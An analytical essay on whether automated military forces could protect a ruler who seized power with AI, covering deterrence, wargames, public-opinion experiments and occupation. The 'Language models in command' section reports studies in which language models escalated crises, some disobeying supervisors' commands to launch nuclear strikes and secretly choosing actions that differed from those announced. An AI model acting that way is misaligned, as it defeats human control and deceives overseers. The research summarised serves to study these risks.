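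Foreign generals have often found dictators' armies much weaker than they looked on paper. An automated force of the same size and cost might be as strong as it looked, and that could matter more than any single weapon.

However, the ruler may instead fear that an engineer has secretly programmed the machines to obey someone else, or that a hacker could turn the whole fleet against him at once. To protect himself, he could divide the machines into separate fleets that can't communicate, refuse software updates, or require his own approval before any large movement. These precautions would weaken the machines in many of the same ways that coup-proofing weakens an army. Fleets that can't share data detect less, and without updates they fall behind an enemy who changes frequencies every week. If every important order has to come from one bunker, that bunker becomes as critical as the command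 centre at Re'im was.

Dividing the fleet would also have a military advantage, since losing one network would not blind the others. The ruler would probably do best with several fleets of different designs that share information about foreign attackers but can't give one another orders. He would need skilled people to build this system, and he would have to trust them.

### Which attacks could they stop?

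Automated defences are more likely to stop a ground invasion than any other kind of attack. Invaders have to move through places the defender can watch, and the targets they present cost far more than the drones that hit them. President Putin said in September 2025 that Russia had more than 700,000 soldiers at the front. Ukraine's drones killed or severely wounded almost 33,000 Russians in September 2026, or nearly 5% of a force that size in one month. At the same rate, the ECOWAS force of 7,000 that entered the Gambia would have had about 330 soldiers killed or severely wounded in a month. France and Nigeria removed mercenaries and mutineers in the Comoros and Benin with hardly any losses, and would have thought much harder about intervening if they had expected hundreds of casualties.

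Ukraine relies on hundreds of thousands of soldiers to hold trenches, lay mines and operate the drones, so its defence isn't proof that machines could stop an attack alone. Neither side controls the air over the front, so the war also doesn't show how well drone crews or automated launchers would survive if enemy aircraft flew overhead all day. A regime with a few thousand good drones might well stop a neighbour with a small army and few aircraft. The United States or China would bomb the same drones for weeks before sending any soldiers across the border. If enough drones survived in basements and garages, they could still cause heavy casualties during the crossing.

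It is harder to judge whether automated defences could stop a raid. Cheap microphones and small armed drones could have made the helicopter flight to Maduro's compound extremely dangerous, and they don't need large radars that would give away their positions. A regional power without stealthy aircraft or strong hackers would probably not risk such a raid. But raiders need a gap in the defences for only a few hours. After careful preparation, Hamas opened one in minutes at the Gaza border, and a superpower would prepare much more carefully than Hamas could. Automated defences might stop the United States from landing a team beside the palace, but they would be less effective against a missile aimed at the ruler's bedroom, because a missile doesn't have to make a return flight.

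Automated defences would be weakest in a long air campaign by a much richer power. Drones with a range of 20 kilometres can't hit aircraft that release their weapons from hundreds of kilometres away. The attacker can deplete the regime's interceptors, then destroy the factories that would replace them. Ukraine has withstood Russian bombardment for years with extensive foreign help, but a regime without a patron would have to do so alone. If two middle powers with similar industries bombed each other, the side with cheaper interceptors might hold out indefinitely.

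A regime may not need to stop an attack if it can hold out against it. In the spring of 2025 the United States bombed the Houthis, the armed movement that rules much of Yemen, for about seven weeks. The Houthis could do little to stop the bombing, but they still had missiles and drones when the two sides agreed to a truce. Iran likewise kept firing for months under far heavier bombing. Small launchers are easy to hide, and an attacker that sends only aircraft can't search every building. An automated regime that could not protect its power stations might still protect enough drones to deter the attacker from sending in soldiers next.

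## Would rivals believe an automated deterrent, and could it start a war by mistake?

Drones in basements and garages might survive weeks of bombing, but they deter an attacker only if the attacker knows about them. Rivals must also believe that the drones work and that the ruler would use them. He could make retaliation more believable by programming them to strike back without waiting for his order, but then a faulty sensor might start a war that nobody wanted.

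### Why software is hard to display

A foreign attaché at a military parade can count the tanks and make a fair guess at what they can do, but can learn much less by looking at drones. A drone that can find a camouflaged truck on its own may look exactly like one that gets lost as soon as somebody jams its radio.

The ruler could invite foreigners to watch a realistic exercise. They would record the drones' frequencies, formations and reactions to decoys, then practise against them. Since identical drones share their flaws, discovering one flaw could help against the whole fleet. If the ruler shows nothing, rivals can't prepare, but they have less reason to be afraid.

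A demonstration that reveals a weakness could invite an attack. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes wargames by Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues in which many players who could exploit a weakness in their opponent's nuclear command system did so. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups with that advantage launched a nuclear attack.

Arms inspectors have solved a similar problem for missiles. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons. No instrument can do this for AI. Researchers can't yet look inside a neural network and show, with evidence all experts would accept, what it will do. The ruler could also change the software as soon as the inspectors left.

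A ruler might do better to show what his machines have done and keep their code secret. Foreign generals take Ukraine's drones seriously because they have seen the drones stop Russian attacks. A new regime would have no such record unless it bought the same models, whose weaknesses its enemies might already know. It could more easily show how many drones it has, and ten thousand mediocre ones could worry even an invader who knows exactly how each one works.

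### A threat that no longer depends on a choice

Rivals may believe that the weapons work but doubt that anyone would use them, especially if doing so would also bring disaster on the ruler. Schelling compared such confrontations to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver sees the other throw his steering wheel out of the window, he knows that he must swerve himself to avoid a crash.

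During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a similar system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, which used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could not reach the country's leaders, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker. That officer could still choose not to launch, so the Soviet Union had not fully committed itself to retaliating. Accounts disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether it ever fully entered service, according to Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*.

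An attacker may doubt that the ruler would order retaliation and that his officers would obey. If it puts the chance of an order at 60% and the chance of obedience at 50%, it expects retaliation with a probability of 30%. Machines that always obey would raise this to 60%. Standing orders would make retaliation certain if the system was switched on and worked. If the attacker thought there was a 40% chance of that, and that otherwise the ruler would decide as before and the machines would obey him, the total would be 76%. An automated system could therefore make rivals more cautious even if they doubted that it was switched on or would work.

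How much automation adds to a ruler's threat depends on what he is threatening to do. It adds little to a threat to fire on soldiers landing on his beaches, because rivals would already expect him to do that. Even scholars who think nuclear threats are mostly useless for coercion accept that they are believable when a country is defending itself against a major attack. Automation adds more when a person might hesitate, for instance over whether to destroy a foreign port in response to a blockade. It also matters if the attacker plans to kill the ruler first, because an automated system could still retaliate after his death.

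### Do people take automatic threats more seriously?

Schwartz and Horowitz tested this on the British public and on members of Parliament. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to attack his troops with missiles or strike aircraft. Everyone first read a vague warning, then an explicit threat to use nuclear weapons, in which either Putin would decide whether to launch or an AI system would launch automatically.

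In the first test, in September 2023, 800 members of the public took part. They thought Russia was about 12 percentage points more likely to carry out the threat when the launch was automatic than when Putin kept control. With an automatic launch, 20% strongly opposed defying Russia, compared with 10.9% when Putin kept control. Participants also rated the risk of an accidental launch over 13 points higher when the launch was automatic.

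The researchers repeated the test in February 2024 with about 1,060 people and milder wording, which no longer said that a computer would make the final decision. Participants still found the automatic threat more believable, but the difference in their willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

The 117 members of Parliament surveyed in October 2024 reacted differently. They put the chance of a Russian nuclear strike at about 39% whether a person or a machine was in charge, yet they were about 9 points less likely to support defying the automatic threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians were less sure of their estimates with nobody to bargain with, or that they expected voters to forgive them more easily for giving in to a machine.

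The effect on politicians was small, at 0.18 points on a seven-point scale, even though the scenario gave the automatic threat a large advantage by stating that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on. A real government would have to find that out for itself, without being able to inspect the software. Russia also has thousands of nuclear warheads, while most rulers who seized a small state would have none. The experiments make it plausible that automation would help a ruler's threats somewhat, but they don't show that it could make up for weak weapons.

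### When the machine is secret or wrong

An automated deterrent cannot deter rivals who don't know it exists. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union has built a doomsday machine that will go off automatically if anyone attacks, but a rogue American general sends his bombers before the Soviets have announced it. In reality, the Soviet Union never announced its own system, Perimeter.

A faulty automated deterrent is more dangerous than a secret one. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly decided that it was a false alarm and reported a malfunction to his superiors. An automatic system would have had no one to question the warning, and an officer who had learned to trust his computer might not have questioned it either.

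More automation might help prevent an accidental war. AI can process far more sensor data than a person can, so it might catch some false alarms. A leader who was sure his forces would retaliate even after his death would also have less reason to rush to launch on a doubtful warning. But developers have to train the AI on simulated nuclear attacks because they have no real ones to use.

Rulers can also train an automated deterrent on data that reflects their own fears. The Soviet Union had a computer program called VRYAN that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Its operators fed it mainly information that fitted what they already believed about American aggression, and this contributed to a nuclear scare in 1983. A ruler who constantly suspects plots could make the same mistake with more advanced software.

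The danger also grows the longer he stays in power. If a system has a 1% chance each year of firing by mistake, it has about an 18% chance of doing so at least once in 20 years, and almost a 40% chance in 50 years. A ruler who expects AI to keep him in power for life should worry about this more than a general who hopes to stay in power past the next election.

### Why speed can make both sides nervous

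GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills* summarises a talk in which Horowitz, a political scientist, examined how autonomous weapons can act faster than people and leave people with less control. In NTI's *Risky Business*, he points out that speed can help a country win sooner but can also make it lose sooner. A government that might lose its air defences in ten minutes has a reason to shoot first, or to let its machines shoot without human approval. In a mild example of how fast automation can go wrong, automated trading wiped around a trillion dollars off the stock market in minutes in 2010. The market recovered, but the damage from bombing a city would be harder to reverse.

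In his 2026 article, Horowitz argues that a government is more likely to automate its nuclear response if it fears losing its weapons or leaders in a first strike. A government confident that it could still retaliate after an attack can wait and check, so it has little reason to take risks with AI.

By this argument, a new automated regime would be among the governments most likely to automate dangerously. Its ruler might have only a few months' worth of weapons and a single bunker, and he would know what happened to Khamenei. Horowitz writes about nuclear-armed states, but a ruler with only missiles and drones would have the same reason to hurry.

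Horowitz also explains why this might not happen. Armies are often slow to trust new technology, and leaders who fear an accident may keep people in charge. He expects users to be overconfident in a new system at first and sometimes too distrustful later, before their expectations match what it can do. That correction depends on someone noticing and reporting failures. A regime with three people at the top and no independent engineers could stay overconfident for a long time.

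### What happened when people played it out

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Wong and colleagues, draws on a wargame set in a future where China dominates its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea try to counterbalance it, and all four have AI and autonomous weapons. Players changed how much autonomy their machines had to signal resolve, and the machines' speed led to unintended escalation.

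RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) describes a wargame whose designers had wondered whether robots might destroy one another without anybody caring. Wong recalls that the first human deaths raised tensions: "It was a different game after that." The report on the game concludes that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding an opponent's signals, especially attempts to calm things down. This was one exploratory game about great powers, so it shows that machines could cause this kind of escalation, but not how often they would.

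Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, isolated the effect of human deaths more carefully. He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave them half an hour to plan a response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams read that the aircraft was a drone, and the other three read that its crew of four had died. None of the drone teams recommended military strikes, and one agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." All three of the other teams recommended strikes.

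Seven teams is a small sample, but the result is unlikely to be a coincidence. If three teams would have chosen strikes whatever they read, exactly those three would land in the crewed group by chance only once in 35 tries. A survey of 158 American officers found the same pattern, even when the pilot survived. Real governments have behaved this way too. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia took no visible action. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria.

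Clashes between an automated regime and a foreign power's drones might therefore stay small, since no one on either side would die. MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* quotes Lin-Greenberg's later book as saying that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder", which gives leaders more options short of war. For the same reason, though, machines can't protect a palace the way a patron's soldiers can. If rivals expect no serious response to the loss of a robot, they can destroy the ruler's border posts a few at a time to see how he responds.

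The ruler might not be as relaxed as the American officers, who were losing one old drone out of a large fleet, because his machines keep him in power. Lin-Greenberg accepts that repeated losses could provoke a stronger response, and that this could happen sooner in a state with fewer drones. The players who showed restraint in Lin-Greenberg's wargames were also human. A machine with orders to answer every attack would respond to the loss of a drone as it would to the death of a crew, unless its designers had programmed it to treat them differently.

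### Language models in command

A ruler without generals might ask an AI system what to do in a crisis, or let it decide. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, play national leaders. Fujimoto and Benz report that all five escalated early, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most of the models occasionally chose violence or nuclear weapons.

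Those models are long obsolete, but Xu and colleagues got similar results from twelve newer ones in 2025. Models with better reasoning were no safer. Some models disobeyed their supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes, which matters for a ruler whose whole plan depends on obedience.

His choice of model would also matter. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) gave seven models questions based on 400 scenarios written by experts. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B recommended escalation significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The researchers stress that such questions often have no correct answer, so the test can show which models are more aggressive but not which give better advice.

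It is also unclear how models compare with people. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) tested simulated players and 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the study found the models significantly more aggressive than the experts.

Payne's own simulations are more elaborate. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear superpowers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. In each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the one they had announced. They had 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one and told only the model that had made the choice. A ruler whose drones fired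 by mistake would be in roughly the same position, since he would know it was an accident but his enemies would see only the attack.

No model gave way or withdrew, even under severe pressure; at most, models reduced the violence. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance, and conflicts escalated faster when each side believed the other's threats. All-out nuclear attacks were rare but did happen.

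That result is a problem for a ruler who relies on believable threats. Schwartz and Horowitz's human participants tended to become less willing to defy a threat when they found it more believable, whereas Payne's models escalated. If both the regime and its rivals took advice from systems like Payne's, a convincing deterrent could make a crisis worse.

Deadlines also changed how the models behaved. Claude Sonnet 4 won every game without a deadline but only a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2 went from winning none to winning three quarters. One model that seemed passive in open-ended games became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat by a fixed time. An invasion imposes a similar deadline, so a ruler who had tested his AI adviser only in calm conditions could be surprised by how it behaved, as could a foreign government that had studied it.

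Games like these differ greatly from the situation of a real regime. The models played a contest with a winner, which may have discouraged them from conceding. They were also general-purpose products that companies have since replaced, and they represented superpowers with large arsenals. A ruler could train his own system to be more cautious or more aggressive. The simulations are good evidence that he shouldn't assume a capable model will be careful, but they don't show how likely his regime would be to start a war.

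### Who could stop a mistake?

Machines could start a fight even without a language model. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, warn that automated self-defence could in effect let a machine start a war. Two countries' underwater drones might react to each other in ways neither government expected, or a system might respond automatically to a cyberattack.

In most governments, someone could then intervene. A duty officer might doubt the data, as Petrov did, or a general might ask for a second report. A diplomat could ring the other side and explain. An automated regime might have only the ruler himself, who could be asleep. Even if he wanted to apologise, he would have to persuade foreigners that the attack had been a malfunction, which would be hard because he had threatened such an attack.

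The ruler could build in a delay or keep a veto for himself, but either would weaken the threat. A better compromise would be to let the machines fire automatically only at things that cross the border, and to decide on long-range attacks himself. Rivals already believe that he would defend his territory, so he would lose little deterrence there, and a false alarm might lead the machines to destroy a stray aircraft instead of a foreign city. But he would have no automatic revenge if an attacker killed him first, and that revenge may be what he most wants.

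Horowitz proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous weapons, modelled on the Cold War agreement about incidents at sea, so that governments could share information and keep accidents from growing into wars. Sixty countries have endorsed a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people should control nuclear weapons. A ruler who had just seized power might be left out of such arrangements. Governments that refused to recognise him would not want to meet his officials, even though they would need a way to reach him in an emergency.

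### Could a ruler show that he means no harm?

Rivals would be less likely to misread an accident if they thought the ruler had no plans to attack them. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how the United States could reassure other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, so that they would be less tempted to attack it first.

A government can make a public promise and arrange to be penalized for breaking it, which political scientists call tying hands. Patell and Guest see two difficulties. The promise has to hold after AI has made the country much stronger, when the gains from breaking it may be far larger than the penalty. The country's intentions may also change, because new leaders take over or power changes the old ones.

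Both difficulties would be worse for an automated regime. The United States has voters and a Congress who could punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign enemy, though Patell and Guest doubt that voters would. A ruler who needs nobody's support has no one at home to punish him. His heir might also have completely different aims.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful about cases where rivals are uncertain. A neighbour that isn't sure the ruler could conquer it, or would want to, may need only a little reassurance to put off a war. They also discuss steps that would make an attack difficult or impossible, whatever the government later wanted.

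For a small regime, the most convincing steps of this kind would probably involve hardware. Foreign governments can look for long-range missiles and bombers by satellite much more easily than they can check what a drone's software will do. A ruler who built only drones with a range of 20 kilometres could still inflict heavy losses on an invader while posing little threat to a distant capital. Even this might not completely reassure neighbours, because in 2025 Ukraine smuggled short-range drones deep into Russia in trucks and used them to hit bombers on their airfields.

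## Do robots also make invasion and occupation cheaper for the attacker?

A ruler with automated forces might face enemies who have them too. Automated defences deter an invasion largely because they could kill many of the invader's soldiers, and that deterrent is weaker if the invader sends machines instead.

Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, argue that autonomous weapons will make wars more common. Governments hesitate to attack partly because voters would blame them for their own soldiers' deaths. If machines replace the soldiers, a strong state can attack a much weaker one with less opposition at home. Better machines make this problem worse, even if they kill fewer civilians in each war, because governments may start more wars. The argument requires only machines that can take over many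 battlefield jobs, not superhuman AI.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues worry about aggression, but the same reasoning applies to removing a tyrant. *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (Walsh and Schulzke, 2018) discusses two writers who welcome the lower risk to the intervening country's soldiers, the journalist Zack Beauchamp and the philosopher Julian Savulescu. Both think governments rarely rescue foreigners when their own soldiers would die doing it, so drones could make humanitarian interventions more common.

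### Do voters support a war more if machines fight it?

Walsh and Schulzke tested whether Americans' support for an attack depends on whether drones carry it out. They showed a representative sample of 1,000 adults a news story about a planned attack on al Qaeda bases in Yemen. Each person read that drones, crewed aircraft or paratroopers would carry it out. The odds of giving the attack the fullest support were 28% lower for those who read about paratroopers than for those who read about drones. The result was similar in a second sample of 1,202 people recruited online.

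People expected fewer Americans to die in a drone attack, but they didn't expect it to succeed more often or to kill fewer civilians. This suggests they preferred drones mainly because drones kept soldiers safe. They supported crewed aircraft about as much as drones, probably because American pilots have rarely died in recent wars. Robots would therefore help a government more with invasions and occupations than with bombing, which voters already see as fairly safe.

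The gap in support between drones and ground troops also depended on the attack's aim. In another experiment, about 300 people read each of twelve stories that combined the three kinds of attack with four aims. For three of the aims, support was 15 to 20 percentage points lower for ground troops than for drones. The gap was only about half as large when the aim was to fight terrorists. One of the other three aims was to save a friendly government from rebels, which resembles Nigeria's rescue of Benin's president. None of the stories was about overthrowing a government, and Walsh and Schulzke expect that support for that would be lower.

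Later studies found smaller effects. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, pointed out that people might draw conclusions from the choice of weapon, such as assuming that a government sends drones because the target is too dangerous for soldiers. Three new experiments led people to believe that the weather had determined whether the military would use drones or ground troops. Support then no longer differed between the two.

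Alparone, Kantorowicz and Klein (2025), in *Comparative Public Attitudes about Drone Strikes*, ran similar experiments with 5,485 people in Italy, Poland and Germany. Average support on a seven-point scale was 4.00 for drones and 3.77 for paratroopers. The difference came mostly from Poland and was not significant in Germany. Telling people that drones would put none of their country's soldiers at risk hardly changed the result, but reminding them that drone strikes had often killed civilians reduced support by more than a point.

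Invading with robots doesn't stop foreign civilian deaths from reducing public support for a war. *Civilian casualties and public support for military action* reports four experiments in the United States and Britain, in which support for using force was always lower when more foreign civilians died. An invader might find it easier to keep public support when fighting an automated regime, because it could destroy much of the regime's army without killing anyone. But the ruler could remove that advantage by hiding drones in apartment blocks.

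An attacker that lets machines decide whom to kill could also lose public support. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026 about six military uses of AI. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country. But attitudes differ between countries. In an experiment reported in Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, people in China supported such weapons more than people in the United States, Brazil and Germany did. Attitudes may also change as the technology improves. *Algorithmic Aversion?* reports that Americans' support depends heavily on whether they think the machines make more mistakes than human operators.

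These experiments only modestly support the claim that robots make attacks politically easier. But in most of them, participants considered a single attack on a few bases, whereas an invasion could kill thousands of soldiers over many months. Walsh and Schulzke cite John Mueller's research on Korea and Vietnam, which found that public support fell as American deaths mounted, with the sharpest drop early on. By reducing such deaths, robots might do a great deal to keep voters from turning against an invasion, even if they do little to make it popular at first.

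Leaders' beliefs about voters matter too. The United States began planning to leave Somalia after losing 18 soldiers in one battle in 1993, and many American officials have since assumed that the public won't accept casualties. Foreign governments have assumed the same. During a confrontation over Taiwan in 1996, a Chinese official told the Americans that they didn't "have the will". A dictator who hopes to deter the United States by killing a few hundred soldiers is relying on the same assumption, and his plan would be less likely to work if the first wave ashore were robots.

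### When is an attack worth it?

A simple formula shows how automation on each side affects deterrence. A government should attack if

p × V − C > 0

where p is the chance of success, V is the value of winning and C is the expected cost of the attack, including dead soldiers, money and any retaliation. All the numbers below are invented, and V is 100 in every case.

Suppose both sides rely on people. The attacker values victory at 100, has a 90% chance of success and expects losses of 60. Its expected gain is 0.9 × 100 − 60 = 30, so it attacks. Now suppose the regime automates its defences. The attacker's chance of success falls to 70%, and its expected losses rise to 90 because many more of its soldiers would die. Its expected gain is now 70 − 90 = −20, so the defences deter it. If the attacker also automates, its chance of success stays at 70%, but its expected losses fall to 50 because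 it would mostly lose machines. Its expected gain is then 70 − 50 = 20, and the attack is worthwhile again.

The formula also gives the lowest value of winning that would justify an attack, C/p. The table adds a fourth case, in which a robot army attacks a regime that still relies on soldiers.

| Attacker | Defender | p | C | Result if V = 100 | Lowest V that justifies an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
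| Human | Human | 0.9 | 60 | 30 | 67 |
| Human | Automated | 0.7 | 90 | −20 | 129 |
| Automated | Automated | 0.7 | 50 | 20 | 71 |
| Automated | Human | 0.9 | 20 | 70 | 22 |

With these numbers, automation protects the regime only if the attacker has automated less. If both sides automate, the regime deters attacks about as well as it did when both relied on people, since the lowest V at which an attack is worthwhile is 71 instead of 67. A ruler who keeps human soldiers while his enemies automate is in the most danger, because even a fairly small prize would then justify an attack.

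The third case depends heavily on how much robots reduce the attacker's cost. If they reduced it only to 75, the result would be −5 and the defences would still deter the attack. The war in Ukraine is much stronger evidence that drones raise the cost of attacking with people than that robots can lower it again. Drones there kill attacking soldiers in large numbers, and they also stopped the large robot assault near Lyman. For now, the second case is probably more realistic for an attacker that doesn't control the air.

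If both sides become highly automated, the outcome will depend more on factories and money and less on courage or population. A small automated regime might then be safe from its neighbours but not from the United States or China, which could replace lost machines far faster than the regime could. If plotters seized the leading AI state, no outside power would have better machines, so robots would not give outsiders the advantage they have in the third case.

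The value of winning matters as much as the robots do. If V were only 10, as it might be for a distant government looking at a coup in a small, poor country, the government would not send even the robot army in the fourth case, because its expected payoff would be 0.9 × 10 − 20 = −11. Robots could make more interventions affordable without raising the value of winning them.

The regime could also try to harm the attacker in other ways. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that a weak state that can't kill an invader's soldiers may turn to terrorism, assassination and attacks on civilians, because it has no other way to hurt the invader. An automated regime would be well placed to do this if it had smuggled small drones abroad before the war. The invader's voters might then find that sending robots to protect their soldiers had put their own cities in danger.

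Even an easy victory can leave the attacker worse off if the occupation that follows is too great a burden. If occupation added a burden of 30 in the third case, the result would fall from 20 to −10.

### What usually happens after foreigners remove a government

Foreign-imposed regime change has a poor record. In *Catastrophic Success*, Downes (2023) collected every case from the past two centuries. He found that removing a foreign government makes civil war in the country more likely, makes later leaders more likely to lose power violently, and doesn't reduce the chance of conflict between the country and the intervening state. Bunk's *Regime Change Doesn’t Work* reports that more than 40% of countries where foreigners imposed a new regime had a civil war within ten years.

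Some of those wars might have happened anyway, because foreigners tend to intervene in countries that are already unstable. Others were part of removing the old regime. After Romania overthrew Hungary's communist government in 1919, for example, the next ruler, Miklós Horthy, had about 5,000 supposed communists and their supporters killed. Still, according to the website E-International Relations, Peic and Reiter found that civil war was eight times as likely after foreigners changed a regime following a war between states.

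The Cato Institute's *Catastrophic Success*, an announcement of a talk by Downes, gives two of his explanations. The first is that the old regime's army falls apart, leaving thousands of trained men armed and unpaid. The United States made this worse in Iraq in 2003 by disbanding the army. The second is that the new leader has to please both his own people and the foreign government that put him in power. If he does what the foreign government wants, his people may rebel, and if he does what they want, he may quarrel with the foreign government.

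An automated regime would have far fewer soldiers who could join a rebellion, so the first danger would be smaller. But looters and gangs could still take its weapons, including drones, which are easier to hide than tanks. If machines had also replaced the police, switching them off would leave nobody to stop the looting. The second danger would remain, because a president who owes his job to foreign robots has the same two masters as one who owes it to foreign soldiers.

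Foreigners rarely succeed in bringing democracy either. Alexander Downes and Jonathan Monten examined 70 cases from the twentieth century in *Forced to Be Free?* (2013) and found that holding elections and building new institutions did little unless the country was already fairly rich, was not deeply divided and had some experience of representative government. West Germany and Japan met these conditions better than Afghanistan did. This is much more encouraging for a rich democracy that has just suffered an AI-enabled coup, where people would remember how the old system worked, than for a country where a long-standing dictator has gradually automated the army.

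Downes and Lindsey O'Rourke argued in *You Can't Always Get What You Want* (2016) that installing a new leader also seldom improves relations between the two countries, since even a friendly leader soon has to answer to people at home who want different things. Restoring an elected president may work better than installing a stranger, because the president already has supporters. Barrow in the Gambia, for example, had won an election, and his country did not have a civil war.

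### How many people does an occupation need?

Military planners often start from a rule of 20 soldiers and police for every 1,000 inhabitants. James Quinlivan, a RAND researcher, popularized this ratio in 1995 by comparing past operations, including Britain's in Malaya and Northern Ireland. The 2006 American counterinsurgency manual recommended 20 to 25. Jeffrey Friedman later studied 171 campaigns and found no such threshold, although larger forces did somewhat better. The rule is a rough guide to what a difficult occupation might need.

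By this rule, a country of 20 million people would need 400,000 soldiers and police. If foreign soldiers filled all of these posts, and each soldier in the country needed two more resting or training at home, the total would be 1.2 million, close to the size of the American active-duty military. Only a few states could attempt this, and none could do it for long without great expense.

An occupier needs far fewer troops where the population welcomes them. By the same rule of 20 per 1,000 residents, the Gambia, with almost two million people, would have needed nearly 40,000. ECOWAS sent about 7,000 and withdrew most of them within weeks. However, the Gambian police and army were still there and did most of the everyday policing. Local police count towards the 20 per 1,000, so an occupier who can keep them has to send fewer people. If machines had replaced the police, the occupier would have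 to supply the whole force or use the machines.

### Could robots do the occupying?

Robots could soon do some of the work of an occupation, such as guarding bridges and power stations, carrying supplies, watching roads and checking vehicles for explosives. If machines did 60% of the work in the country of 20 million, the occupier would still need 160,000 people there. Today's machines would replace fewer people than this suggests, because each one generally needs an operator, although the operators could work safely from far outside the country. The robots that Davidson and his co-authors imagine, which can do anything a soldier can, would replace far more.

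The harder part of an occupation is telling enemies from ordinary people, which Walsh and Schulzke call the identification problem. Insurgents wear no uniforms and live among civilians, so an occupier who guesses wrong kills innocent people, and the insurgents can then present themselves as protectors. In Afghanistan, support for the American-led coalition fell in villages where it had harmed civilians. Drones that watch a district all day could reduce these mistakes. But their footage can't easily show why two families are feuding or whether an informer is lying to settle a debt, and robots could make the same mistake in a hundred villages at once.

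Robots might also change how people feel about an occupation. The presence of foreign troops is among the surest ways to win support for an insurgency, according to E-International Relations. Machines wouldn't rob people or take revenge for a dead friend, and insurgents couldn't shock the occupier's voters by killing them. But people can plead with a soldier at a checkpoint, and some would find it humiliating to obey a foreign machine. Simmons-Edler and colleagues think a human presence can make an occupation more humane and show that the occupier means to follow the laws of war. They also warn that journalists and politicians would find it harder to learn about abuses if few people were there to see them.

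A government could keep robots in another country for decades without losing a soldier. That could help if the new government there needed long-term protection, as West Germany's did. But it could also let the occupier stay long after the people wanted it to leave, because voters at home would have little reason to demand a withdrawal. Simmons-Edler and colleagues fear this kind of endless war. Insurgents who couldn't drive out the occupier by killing its soldiers might instead kill the local people who worked for it.

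### Would people freed from an automated regime resist less?

There are good reasons to think that a country ruled through robots would be easier to occupy. In many countries, the people who fight a foreign occupier lost something when the old government fell. Iraq's insurgency drew on former soldiers and members of Saddam Hussein's party, who had lost their jobs and status. A ruler who didn't need human supporters to stay in power would have given few people jobs or privileges worth fighting for. He might also have confiscated people's guns and destroyed the parties, unions and religious networks through which they could organise a rebellion.

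But people resist occupations for other reasons too. They may resent foreign rule even if they hated the dictator, or fear that a rival ethnic group will take control. If the ruler had shared the wealth his machines produced, an invasion that destroyed the factories might also leave many people poorer. Gratitude also fades, and most people in the Gambia eventually wanted ECOWAS troops to leave.

Forming a new government would also be harder without those organisations. Few people might know how to run the ports or collect taxes, especially if machines had been doing those jobs for a long time.

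### What if the victor keeps the machines?

An invader with too few soldiers and no local police would find it easiest to take over the regime's automated forces, which would already be in place, with maps of every street and perhaps a file on every inhabitant. If these forces obeyed whoever held the right codes, the invader could have a complete police force on the day the ruler surrendered.

The chance to capture the machines intact would make an attack more attractive. In the third case above, if capturing them raised the value of winning from 100 to 120, the result would rise from 20 to 0.7 × 120 − 50 = 34, and the invader would also save most of the cost of an occupation. The ruler could respond by programming his machines to destroy themselves if he lost. Rival powers would also have a reason to oppose the invasion, since a successful invader would gain a second automated army.

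For the people of the country, an intervention could replace one automated regime with another. Downes's second explanation for civil war assumes that a leader who serves foreigners has to worry about his own people. With an automated police force, he could ignore their anger, do what his foreign patron wanted and stay in office. Both civil war and democracy would then be less likely, so a low number of rebellions would be a misleading sign that the intervention had succeeded.

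The intervening country could also be in danger. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that replacing soldiers with autonomous weapons threatens representative government unless careful safeguards against misuse are in place. A president who had conquered and policed a foreign country with robots would command a force already tested in controlling a population, and few soldiers would be in a position to refuse to use it at home.

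The invader could reduce these dangers by agreeing in advance to disarm the machines on a fixed schedule while it trained human police. Until then, every order to the armed machines could require approval from both the restored government and an international body. Engineers from several countries would need to check that nobody had kept secret access. These safeguards would be slower and more expensive than using the codes, and the invader would give up much of what made the victory cheap. It would be most tempted to keep using the machines in countries where it had sent the fewest people.

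## Would rivals attack early, and would they aim at the regime's computers?

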